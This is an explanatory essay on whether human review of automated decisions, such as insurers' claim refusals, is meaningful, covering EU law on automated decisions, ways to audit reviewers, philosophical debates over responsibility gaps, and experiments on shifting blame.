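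Some reviewers do catch errors. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and a blood test in 2021 confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna used PxDx to refuse payment of the $350 bill for the test. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. He then went to an external reviewer, a doctor who did not work for Cigna. After that doctor read his medical record and found that the test was necessary, Cigna paid.

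The external reviewer had the patient's record, enough time to read it, and the authority to overturn the decision, and did not have to defend an employer's earlier refusal. The second Cigna doctor apparently looked at the records too, so time and information were not enough in that case.

Such errors appear to be common among the cases people contest. Potter reports that private Medicare insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded, reversing over 300,000 refusals. These figures are weak evidence about the refusals that nobody contested.

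Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and co-authors' review of more than a hundred experiments, which helps to explain when a person is worth adding. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in tasks that involved decisions. But where the AI was not better than the people, combining them brought gains. This was the case for the external reviewer, because a doctor with a patient's record can see things that do not show up in a comparison of billing codes. Green's criticism therefore applies to reviewers whose value nobody has tested, and is not a reason to abolish appeals.

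### What European law counts as involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises with safeguards. Because of the word "solely", organisations may be tempted to have an employee click "approve" and then treat the decision as human.

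The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The person responsible needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had calculated a credit score for someone whom a lender then refused. The agency argued that it had only produced a score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, take this to mean that Article 22 can apply even when the person making the final decision has real power to decide otherwise.

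If the insurer in this report operated in the EU, Article 22 would probably still apply to its system despite the reviewer's name on each refusal. The insurer might rely on the exception for contracts, but its customers could then demand that a person hear their side and reconsider the refusal.

The SCHUFA test can cover decisions that a person has really reviewed. For example, a reviewer may read the whole file, have full authority, and defer to the system because its record is better than hers. The decision may still depend decisively on the system's output. The law can therefore protect customers even when the reviewer has behaved reasonably.

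Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output and to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on it, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to Lavender.

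Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a duty to make overseers aware of automation bias would be easy to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind. Article 14 places the duty on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation that uses the system sets the workload. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the organisation should also have to make overseers aware of the bias, and that both duties require measures that work. They warn that providers may settle for a notice. That might achieve little, since a reminder to "verify" did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment.

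Proving a breach would also be difficult. One wrong approval does not show bias, because attentive reviewers make mistakes too, and experiments in a particular workplace are slow and expensive. For some decisions, such as whether a hiring shortlist was fair, people may not agree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told and the time stamps on their decisions.

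### Signs of a real review

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight in its briefing, which it offers as practical advice, not legal interpretation. The overseer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the authority to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. An auditor cannot observe all of these directly but can look for evidence of them.

Time per case is the easiest sign of real review to measure. The auditor should compare it with how long a competent person needs for that kind of case, since a glance may be enough to confirm that a photograph shows a car but not that an operation is unnecessary. Averages can mislead, because a reviewer who spends ten minutes on one claim and then approves 99 in a batch has averaged about six seconds. The auditor therefore needs the time stamp for each decision and a record of which documents the reviewer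 opened. A long interval alone is weak evidence of review, because the reviewer may have been away from her desk.

The override rate is harder to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Their review was perfect if the system was wrong only in the 5% of cases they overrode, but if it was wrong in 20% of cases, they missed most of the errors. An auditor therefore needs an independent estimate of the system's error rate. At the insurer, a reviewer who caught 60% of errors and never overturned a correct decision would override 0.3% of claims. She would have about a 5% chance of going 1,000 claims without an override, so a run that long would be a reason to look more closely at her work.

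Planted errors give more direct evidence. Airports already use them, projecting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and telling screeners at once whether they caught them. An insurer could mix 50 altered files into the normal workload and count how many its reviewers catch. It could then give the same kind of file to reviewers with an hour to spare. If the catch rate rises from 30% to 90% with the extra time, the workload is the problem, but if it stays at 30%, the reviewers probably lack information or skill. The insurer should also process some overrides as usual before revealing the test, to find out whether the refusal changes or a manager restores it.

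Finally, an auditor should find out what happens to reviewers who disagree with the system. An override may require a written justification while an approval takes one click, or it may count against a monthly target. The auditor should check records like those the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce, on evaluations, pay and discipline. However, such records don't show every pressure on reviewers. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had stated those interests. An auditor should therefore also interview reviewers in confidence, including some who have left.

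## Whether anyone is responsible for what a system does

A reviewer who had only seconds to check a refusal can fairly say that she is not to blame for missing an error. Some philosophers think that when a learning system causes harm, everyone involved may have a similar excuse, so nobody is to blame. Others reply that this rarely happens, or that it matters less than it seems.

To compare these views, suppose the insurer buys a claims model from a supplier and retrains it every night. One night, the new data include fraudulent claims from a clinic that had pretended to treat a rare nerve disease. The next morning, the model starts refusing every claim for that disease. It wrongly refuses ten patients a day, but because only about one claim in 20,000 is for the disease, its overall error rate rises from 0.5% to 0.505%.

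The supplier had warned in its manual that updates can make the model less reliable for rare conditions. The insurer's engineer tested the update on 20,000 random claims, only one of which concerned the disease, and counted 101 errors, close to the usual 100. The operations director had chosen nightly updates and a team of ten reviewers, who share 20,000 refusals a day, which leaves 14.4 seconds for each. One reviewer approved the refusal of a man who needed weekly infusions. By the time the insurer found the fault three weeks later, he had permanently lost the use of a hand.

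### The argument for a gap

The best-known argument that nobody may be to blame comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Some learning systems cause harm that their makers and users could neither control nor foresee.
3. The system itself is not a fit subject for blame.
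4. Therefore, nobody is to blame for some of the harm that learning systems cause.

Matthias starts from the way people usually divide responsibility for machines. Operators learn from a manual what a machine will do, which gives them control over it. If a candle in ordinary use burns down a house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. The technician is not at fault, and society bears the cost.

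Learning machines make such cases common, because no manual can specify what they will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will become close to optimal in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait. A machine that learns by trial and error must also make some errors. The supplier of the claims model could make the same argument about the nerve disease.

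Matthias considers whether an expert could check the machine's output and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, since nobody would need the program if an expert were always available. He adds that people cannot supervise a machine that has information they lack or that handles too many variables too quickly. The insurer's use of reviewers shows how this remedy can fail, because a reviewer with 14.4 seconds has too little control to take on the blame.

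### Sparrow's version for weapons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a similar argument about war. It describes a hypothetical case in which an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a truly autonomous machine can make choices that they did not predict or encourage. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who is too autonomous for an officer to control but not autonomous enough to be responsible.

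Sparrow then adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. Killing people with a weapon that nobody can answer for treats them "like vermin". An army could punish the commander anyway, but that would be unfair. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

This argument applies only to machines that choose their own ends in a fairly strong sense. Sparrow accepts that today's weapons are more like artillery, where the officer who gives the order to fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. The insurer's model has no ends of its own either, so on Sparrow's view the director is responsible for its misses. Matthias's argument is broader because it requires only that a machine be unpredictable.

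Few people dispute the third premise. Sparrow argues that punishment must make its subject suffer in a way that would evoke sympathy if the subject turned out to be innocent. On this view, a machine that could suffer like this would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, agrees that blaming a machine is absurd while it cannot feel the effects, but allows that this may change. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the opposite view. The claims model, at least, can be "punished" only by retraining it, which is a repair.

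### Blame for the decision to use it

The usual objection to the first two premises is that people can be to blame for starting something they know they will not be able to control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He cannot control the car during the seizure and could not have known when it would come. But he knew he might have one, and he chose to drive when he could have stayed at home. Similarly, the user of a self-driving car cannot predict a particular collision but knows that cars hit cyclists.

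The insurer's director could have predicted that an update would sooner or later go wrong for some rare condition, because the manual said so, though not that it would be this nerve disease on that night. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, draw a similar conclusion about a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. According to Da Silva's survey *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), Königs goes further and calls the gap a "philosophical mirage", because a reckless or malicious developer or user is always behind the harm.

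Matthias anticipated part of this. In a footnote, he accepts that a lift manufacturer might be to blame for selling the lift without proper warnings, but says that this is a different point and that there may have been no safer lift to sell. He also argues that people cannot do without learning machines, because simpler ones cannot handle the same tasks. If he is right, the comparison with the driver is unfair, because the driver could have taken a bus. If the insurer's staff used to get 2% of claims wrong, going back to them would mean 4,000 errors a day instead of 1,000, so the director can hardly be blamed for using a model at all.

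But the director had other choices besides using the model or abandoning it. The insurer had old claims for the nerve disease on file. If the engineer had tested the update on 50 of them, she would have found 50 refusals, and the insurer could have kept the previous night's version running while she investigated. The director is to blame for releasing updates without a simple test for a danger he knew about, and for presenting 14.4 seconds as a review. Matthias's footnote does not excuse him, since a safer option was available.

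The 2025 chapter concedes that the objection has a limit, because there may still be a gap in responsibility where nobody could or should have foreseen the harm. Much therefore depends on how broadly people describe what was foreseeable. A useful description is one from which the director could have worked out what to test. "Something will go wrong" is too broad, because it is true of every machine, and "An update will refuse everyone with this disease on Tuesday" is so narrow that hardly anyone would ever be to blame.

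### Many hands

Another objection is that the gap is real but has little to do with learning machines. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. A common example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had fallen asleep without closing the doors, nobody had checked them, and the ship had design faults.

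Philosophers disagree about whether the ferry disaster is an example of a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* denies that it is, because several people were responsible and the difficulty was finding out who was responsible for what. Philip Pettit uses the disaster as an example of a gap, because the courts did not penalise anyone in proportion to what had happened. Da Silva follows Pettit's usage and defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility a harm seems to call for and the amount that theories can assign. On this definition, a gap can exist even if several people are partly to blame.

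The insurer's case has the same structure. The engineer used the standard test without asking what it would miss. The reviewer clicked "approve" without complaining about the pace. The director never asked how the engineer tested updates for rare conditions. If the engineer and the reviewer each deserve a mild reprimand and the director a severe one, the reprimands together may still seem too little for the loss of a hand.

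*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed new responsibility gap from AI is always an older problem. Either many individuals each contributed to the harm, or a group such as a company is responsible as an agent in its own right. Pettit holds that companies are responsible in this second way. On that view, the insurer is to blame for a procedure that failed the patient, even if no employee designed the whole of it. But blaming a company may not give people everything they want from blame, because a company cannot feel remorse or pain.

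Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that bureaucracies could produce responsibility gaps long before machine learning, but argue that opaque AI systems make these gaps worse, because each person in the chain finds it harder to foresee the result and so has a better excuse. The engineer had this excuse to some extent, since the model contained no written rule to "refuse this disease". If she had typed that rule by mistake, the source of the error would have been clear.

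A responsibility gap can also arise in a small group. Da Silva describes a committee of three that may cut employees' pay to fund safety measures only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. Each member says no to a different question and so opposes the cut, but every question gets two yes votes and the cut goes ahead. All three can truthfully say that they did not want it. The number of people involved therefore does not explain every gap, though the example supports the view that gaps can arise without AI.

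### Kiener's abundance

Maximilian Kiener thinks the problem is too much responsibility rather than too little. In *AI and Responsibility*, he calls a person "strictly morally answerable" for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. His example is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. People would rightly be appalled if the driver shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology.

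Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. Someone who fails to do what they had a reason to do still has a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow. Similarly, a driver has an obligation to protect pedestrians, so if he kills one despite taking care, he should at least answer for it. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof, and some philosophers reject it. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement.

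With a complex system, many people meet Kiener's two conditions. A necessary contribution to a harm is enough, even if it would have been too small to cause the harm by itself, and sharing responsibility does not make anyone less answerable. A larger contribution may give a person a stronger duty to answer, or a duty to answer first. In the insurer's case, the patient could demand an explanation from the supplier, the engineer, the director and perhaps the reviewer. The reviewer's job was to guard against wrong refusals, but an obligation that she had no time to carry out may not be a real one.

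Defenders of the responsibility gap can accept all of this, because Kiener is writing about answerability and the gap Matthias describes mainly concerns blame. The lorry driver has to answer to the parents because he is not to blame and needs to show it. However, Matthias's own definition of responsibility includes both being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked and being a proper target for resentment or praise. Kiener gives a good answer to the first part, but the patient can get explanations from several people and still find that none of them deserves his resentment.

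### Whether a gap does any harm

Even if a responsibility gap exists, it may be acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would tolerate the same from AI if it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each individual as low as possible, and fails no more often than is technically unavoidable.

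The insurer's update fails this test. The overall error rate barely moved, but for people with the nerve disease it rose to 100%. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object that the test leaves the main question open, because people disagree about what counts as reasonable care when a system's behaviour depends on its supplier, users and data. If engineers decide, they may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect. For much the same reason, courts have become less willing to let doctors alone decide what counts as medical negligence.

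*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers what people would lose without blame. One purpose of blame is to prevent a repetition, which an engineer can do by correcting the model. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, which people can also do in other ways, such as at a funeral. The chapter does not claim that this makes blame pointless. Correcting the model fixes only the fault that has come to light. The director could correct it for the nerve disease and keep the same tests and the same ten reviewers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm. Sparrow insists that relatives have a right to know who was responsible for a death and why, which they would not learn from a funeral.

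John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are desirable. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and the person who has to choose may suffer badly. Handing such a choice to a machine spares people that burden. This might apply to deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed. The argument does not apply to the insurer, since paying for the infusions would have wronged nobody.

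The law can also require someone to compensate the patient even if no one was at fault. Christian List proposes one such rule, strict liability, as a second-best solution where an AI system cannot itself be responsible. Compensation would matter a great deal to someone who has lost the use of a hand. But Da Silva notes that making a person pay does not make them morally responsible, so the original gap may remain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that liability does little about risks that have not yet caused provable harm, and that some companies can easily afford to pay. Matthias seems to share the last concern, since he told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

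### Which gaps speed and data widen

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four kinds, and speed and large amounts of data affect them differently.

The **culpability gap**, the one in Matthias's argument, occurs when nobody deserves blame for a harm. Speed and data volume both widen it for people close to the decision, because the reviewer had no time and the engineer could not have read a night's worth of claims. Neither is much of an excuse for the director, who had months to consider how fast the system should change and how many people should check it.

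In a **moral accountability gap**, people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. Large volumes of data widen this gap most, because a model can learn a connection that nobody has noticed. Speed matters less if there are good records, because people can explain the decision later, although the reviewer will remember nothing about the 14.4 seconds spent on it.

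A **public accountability gap** arises when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to a forum such as a parliament. It would exist here if the insurer ran a state health scheme. Officials who used to decide cases at their own discretion have lost much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and whom the public seldom sees. As organisations share more data, a citizen may also be unable to find out which organisation introduced a mistake. Faster systems give the forum more decisions to ask about, but large flows of data do more to hide who made them.

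An **active responsibility gap** arises when people who have a duty to prevent harm do not know they have it, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The insurer's engineer might think that rare diseases are the medical department's responsibility, while the doctors there think that testing software is the engineers' responsibility. Working with so much data requires specialists, who can easily each assume that a duty belongs to someone else, and nightly updates give them little time to notice. This is probably the easiest gap to close, because the insurer can assign the duty to a named person in advance.

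Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat a victim's difficulty in obtaining compensation as one result of the culpability gap, rather than as a fifth gap. Compensation is still worth considering separately, because the insurer can compensate a patient without finding anyone to blame. The system's speed raises the number of wrong refusals to about 210 over the three weeks, and the volume of data makes it harder for each victim to prove what went wrong, but lawmakers can still decide beforehand who will pay.

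### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments wanted to keep such control, but nobody had said exactly what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing. Having a person in the loop is not enough to satisfy either, since that person might just press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

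A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the idea with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in it. The program gave the right answers, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

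The insurer's updated model makes the same kind of mistake. The insurer wants to refuse fraudulent claims, so the test is whether the model would have paid an honest claim for the nerve disease. It would not have, because it based its refusals on the name of the disease, which happened to coincide with fraud in one night's data.

The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can and cannot do. That person must also be aware that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that responsibility. The comparison is with a drunk driver, who cannot control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. Responsibility for the refusal traces back from the reviewer's click to the director's decisions about testing and staffing. But the insurer did not meet the condition, because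 the director did not understand how the tests worked and the engineer had no say over the number of reviewers.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss pilots, whose aircraft can swerve automatically to avoid a collision. A pilot should check in advance whether the system will let him do what he ought to, and designers should make that check possible. The reviewer could likewise tell on her first day that 14.4 seconds was not enough. If she kept quiet, she is partly responsible for the lack of time, though not for failing to spot the nerve disease. If she complained and the director ignored her, that responsibility is his too.

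The two conditions are more useful for designing a system than for deciding afterwards who was to blame. Tracking does not specify whose reasons matter, so the insurer's finance department and its patients might disagree about which reasons the model should follow. A system can also be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that a system can meet the conditions if it rewrites itself and nobody can show that the changes follow people's reasons. A model that changes every night is close to such a system, unless somebody tests each version before it replaces the last.

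### The same patient and a careful insurer

So far the insurer has been careless, so it is fairly easy to find someone to blame. Suppose instead that it tests every update on old claims for each rare disease, gives reviewers half an hour for each refusal and lets them consult a specialist. A named manager who understands the tests approves each version. One day the model refuses the patient because of a combination of facts that has never occurred before, and the reviewer and the specialist both examine the case properly and make the same honest mistake. The table shows who would be responsible under each position.

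| Position | Careless insurer | Careful insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody for the refusal itself, though perhaps the director for ignoring the warning | Nobody |
| Blame for deployment | The director, for taking a known risk | Still the director, as a candidate for blame, if this kind of harm was foreseeable |
| Many hands | The director, engineer and reviewer, each for a part, or the company | No individual has a fault to share, which leaves at most the company |
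| Kiener | Everyone who contributed and had a duty to guard against wrong refusals, for explaining their part | The same, although nobody was at fault |
| Acceptable gaps | The director, for leaving some patients at an avoidable risk | Nobody, and this is tolerable |
| Tracking and tracing | The director, for the tests and the staffing | The manager who approved the version, for explaining it, but probably not for blame |

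Most of the positions can support blaming the careless director. They differ mainly over the careful insurer, the case in which Matthias's premises are most plausible. Blaming the director in that case because wrong refusals are a foreseeable kind of harm seems too harsh, since by the same reasoning we would blame every surgeon whose patient dies of a known complication. It is more reasonable to say that nobody is to blame, but that several people owe the patient an explanation and the insurer should pay for his treatment and compensate him for his injury.

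Philosophers disagree about whether automated systems can create a "responsibility gap", where no one is responsible for what a system does, partly because they disagree about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the disagreement about responsibility to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". On one view, a person is responsible if she has certain capacities, such as control and knowledge, whatever anyone else thinks. On the other, which Strawson made influential, whether she is responsible depends on people's practices of holding each other responsible, as long as their reactions are fitting. Oimann and Tollon found no author who held the second view and believed that responsibility gaps exist.

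This makes sense, because practices can change. If people came to expect those who release automated systems to accept blame for whatever the systems do, and such blame were fitting, the careful insurer's director would be responsible. But a practice can also be mistaken. Oimann and Tollon point out that young children would not become responsible just because most people started to blame them. Any new practice would therefore need a reason to hold the director responsible rather than the reviewer, who is easier to find and whose name is on the refusal.

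## How responsibility is shifted to a system or to the person beside it

Customers, managers and courts have to decide whom to blame for an automated decision, even though philosophers disagree about who is responsible. The people they might blame have a reason to shift responsibility, and may say the fault lies with the system or with whoever was working beside it.

Transferring responsibility to a system can mean four different things. An insurer's director may delegate a task by letting software decide claims. A reviewer who approves the software's refusals may feel less responsible for them than if she had decided alone. When a customer complains, the reviewer may use the software as an excuse, saying that the computer refused the claim. The customer, a regulator or a court may then accept the excuse and stop asking questions.

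Responsibility shifts to a system or to the person beside it only if somebody accepts the excuse. A director who delegates every claim can still be held responsible for all of them. Feeling responsible is also different from being blamed, since a reviewer can feel terrible about a refusal that everyone else blames on the computer.

### Whether the duty to answer can move

A doctor who goes off shift hands responsibility for her patients to a colleague, who agrees to take them, can object if he has too many, and can explain his decisions if one of them dies. Software can do some of the doctor's work but cannot agree to take responsibility for it, so whoever handed over the task still has to answer for the result.

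*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which argues that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable". The conclusion does not follow if a person agrees to answer for the computer's decisions. An insurer can reasonably let software pay windscreen claims if a director will explain and correct any mistakes.

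Liability is easier to transfer than responsibility, because a contract can oblige the software's supplier to pay for errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people often conflate the two, but a patient whom the supplier compensates still does not know why the insurer refused his treatment.

Delegating a task does not by itself remove blame. A director who stops reading claims can no longer misread one, but he becomes responsible for choosing and supervising the person or system that reads them instead.

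### Wiener's motive and Weizenbaum's missing author

Wiener warned in 1960 that people may understand a machine too late. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), he suggested that some people might find this convenient. He described a type of engineer, the "gadget worshiper", who admires machines because they are faster and more accurate than people. Wiener suspected that this engineer also wanted to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it on chance, on superiors whose policies he cannot question, or on a device that he cannot fully understand but that has "a presumed objectivity".

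Wiener's examples of people shifting responsibility include shipwrecked sailors who draw lots to decide whom to eat first, the blank cartridges given to some members of a firing squad, and the defence of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps and said he had followed orders. Wiener predicted that the official who launched the next nuclear war would soothe his conscience in the same way. He admitted that the motive is hard to establish in any particular case.

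The examples shift responsibility in different ways. A blank cartridge lets each member of the firing squad doubt that he killed anyone. Eichmann did not deny his part in the deportations but said that the choice was not his. The court rejected this defence. The sailors are responsible for agreeing to draw lots, but the draw may still be the fairest way to choose. A reviewer at the insurer could likewise doubt that her click mattered, say that company policy required it, or insist that the software treats everyone alike.

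In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1972) argued that policy makers had handed their decisions to a technology they did not understand, while believing that they still made policy, and that as a result "responsibility has altogether evaporated". He described the systems on which governments and armies relied, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam, as "enormous patchworks". Teams had assembled them over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time anyone used them.

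Weizenbaum argued that this also left people with no basis for challenging what the machine produced. He contrasted the patchwork programs with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. Unless Mathlab has a fault, a user who thinks one of its results is wrong must be disagreeing with a particular mathematical theory, and can say which. Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author's values and disagree with them. People could not do this with the patchwork programs, because there was no author whose values they could imagine.

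This goes too far. A customer can challenge a refusal without knowing how the system reached it, for example by producing a receipt that shows the right date. Challenging the policy behind the refusal is much harder if nobody can state it. Weizenbaum's own account also doesn't show that responsibility had evaporated. He accused the policy makers of abdicating it, which is an act people can answer for, and he wrote that computer scientists are as responsible for their actions as everyone else.

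### Four barriers to accountability

Cooper and colleagues revisit four barriers to accountability that their co-author, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, described in 1996. One is the problem of many hands, which is worse in software because programs incorporate other people's programs. Companies now also build on models that others have trained, and many people contributed to those models too.

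Another barrier is the habit of calling errors "bugs", as if they were natural hazards that no programmer could avoid. Weizenbaum mentions a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons in September 1971. Calling this a bug does not settle whether proper testing would have caught it. Whether a programmer is at fault can also change over time, because once a tool exists that finds a certain kind of error, a programmer who does not use it may be negligent.

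Nissenbaum called a third barrier "ownership without liability". Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use their licence terms to disclaim responsibility for any harm. Cooper and colleagues add that suppliers cite trade secrets when they refuse access to independent auditors. Someone harmed by the software may therefore be unable to claim compensation or find out what went wrong.

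The remaining barrier is the computer as scapegoat. Nissenbaum observed that once people have found one explanation for an error, they tend to underestimate the part that others played. A computer is a plausible culprit because it often does work that someone in a position of responsibility used to do. If software takes over refusing claims from a claims manager, customers may blame the software as they would once have blamed her. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which is a cause of the death but has no intentions.

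Cooper and colleagues describe more recent versions of the excuse. Suppose engineers promise that a tumour detector will be right 94% of the time, and it is. When it misses a patient's tumour, they can say that it is performing as expected. But people decided that a 6% error rate was good enough, and they could have had a doctor check the doubtful cases. Engineers can also blame chance, because training a model on the same data in a different order can produce different mistakes. If nobody accepts the promised error rate as an excuse, they can call the error a bug, and if that fails too, they can go back to the error rate.

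### What people will pay to punish

Economists test whether people accept an excuse by letting them spend money on punishment. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) divided students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could split 20 points equally, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the two others. A could also leave the choice to B. One of the two other players could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group. In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die, and everyone knew it had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split.

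The table shows the average punishment after an unfair split.

| Version | Who made the unfair choice | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A could delegate to B | A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A could delegate to B | B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A could delegate to the die | A | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A could delegate to the die | The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B cut A's punishment by 69%, even though A could have guaranteed a fair split. Many players apparently anticipated this, since only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. Delegating also earned A the most, an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. When other students played the game ten times, the punishers did not learn to recognise delegation as a way to avoid punishment, and the share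 of players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

The die is the closest thing in this experiment to a machine, since it cannot intend anything or deserve blame. Delegating the decision to it cut A's punishment by only 36%. The punishers partly accepted chance as an excuse, but still took far more points from A than from anyone else.

People can also blame somebody who had no power to prevent the harm. *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) extended the experiment by letting the decision-maker delegate to a person who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Compared with choosing directly, delegating still reduced the decision-maker's punishment and increased the intermediary's. The insurer's customers might similarly blame a reviewer whose approval is only a formality.

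The tactic can backfire. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be split. Recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily when blame could be shifted and a spokesperson announced an unfair split. The researchers attribute this to how the spokespeople delivered the news.

People who escape punishment by delegating may still feel guilty. Kandul and Kirchkamp (2016), in *Do I care if others lie*, had pairs of participants tell a third person which of five boxes contained that person's prize. Each member of the pair could send the message or leave it to the other. When lying would earn the pair money, 31% delegated, compared with 10% when it would not. When there was money to be made from lying, people who were themselves prepared to tell the truth delegated more often than those who were prepared to lie (47%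 against 27%), perhaps because they hoped the other person would lie for them. Those who delegated gave more money to a stranger afterwards than those who did not. They may have felt guilty, or generous people may dislike sending a lie themselves.

### Sharing the blame with a machine

Experiments with machines give less consistent results. *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) found that people chose more selfishly when they shared a decision with a computer than when they decided alone. But participants behaved much the same way with a human partner, so sharing the decision seems to matter more than who or what they share it with.

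*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports that participants said they felt no less responsible or guilty when their partner was a computer than when it was a person. An earlier version of the study (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017) had reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility. The later result is the better guide, but the change between versions is a reason for caution.

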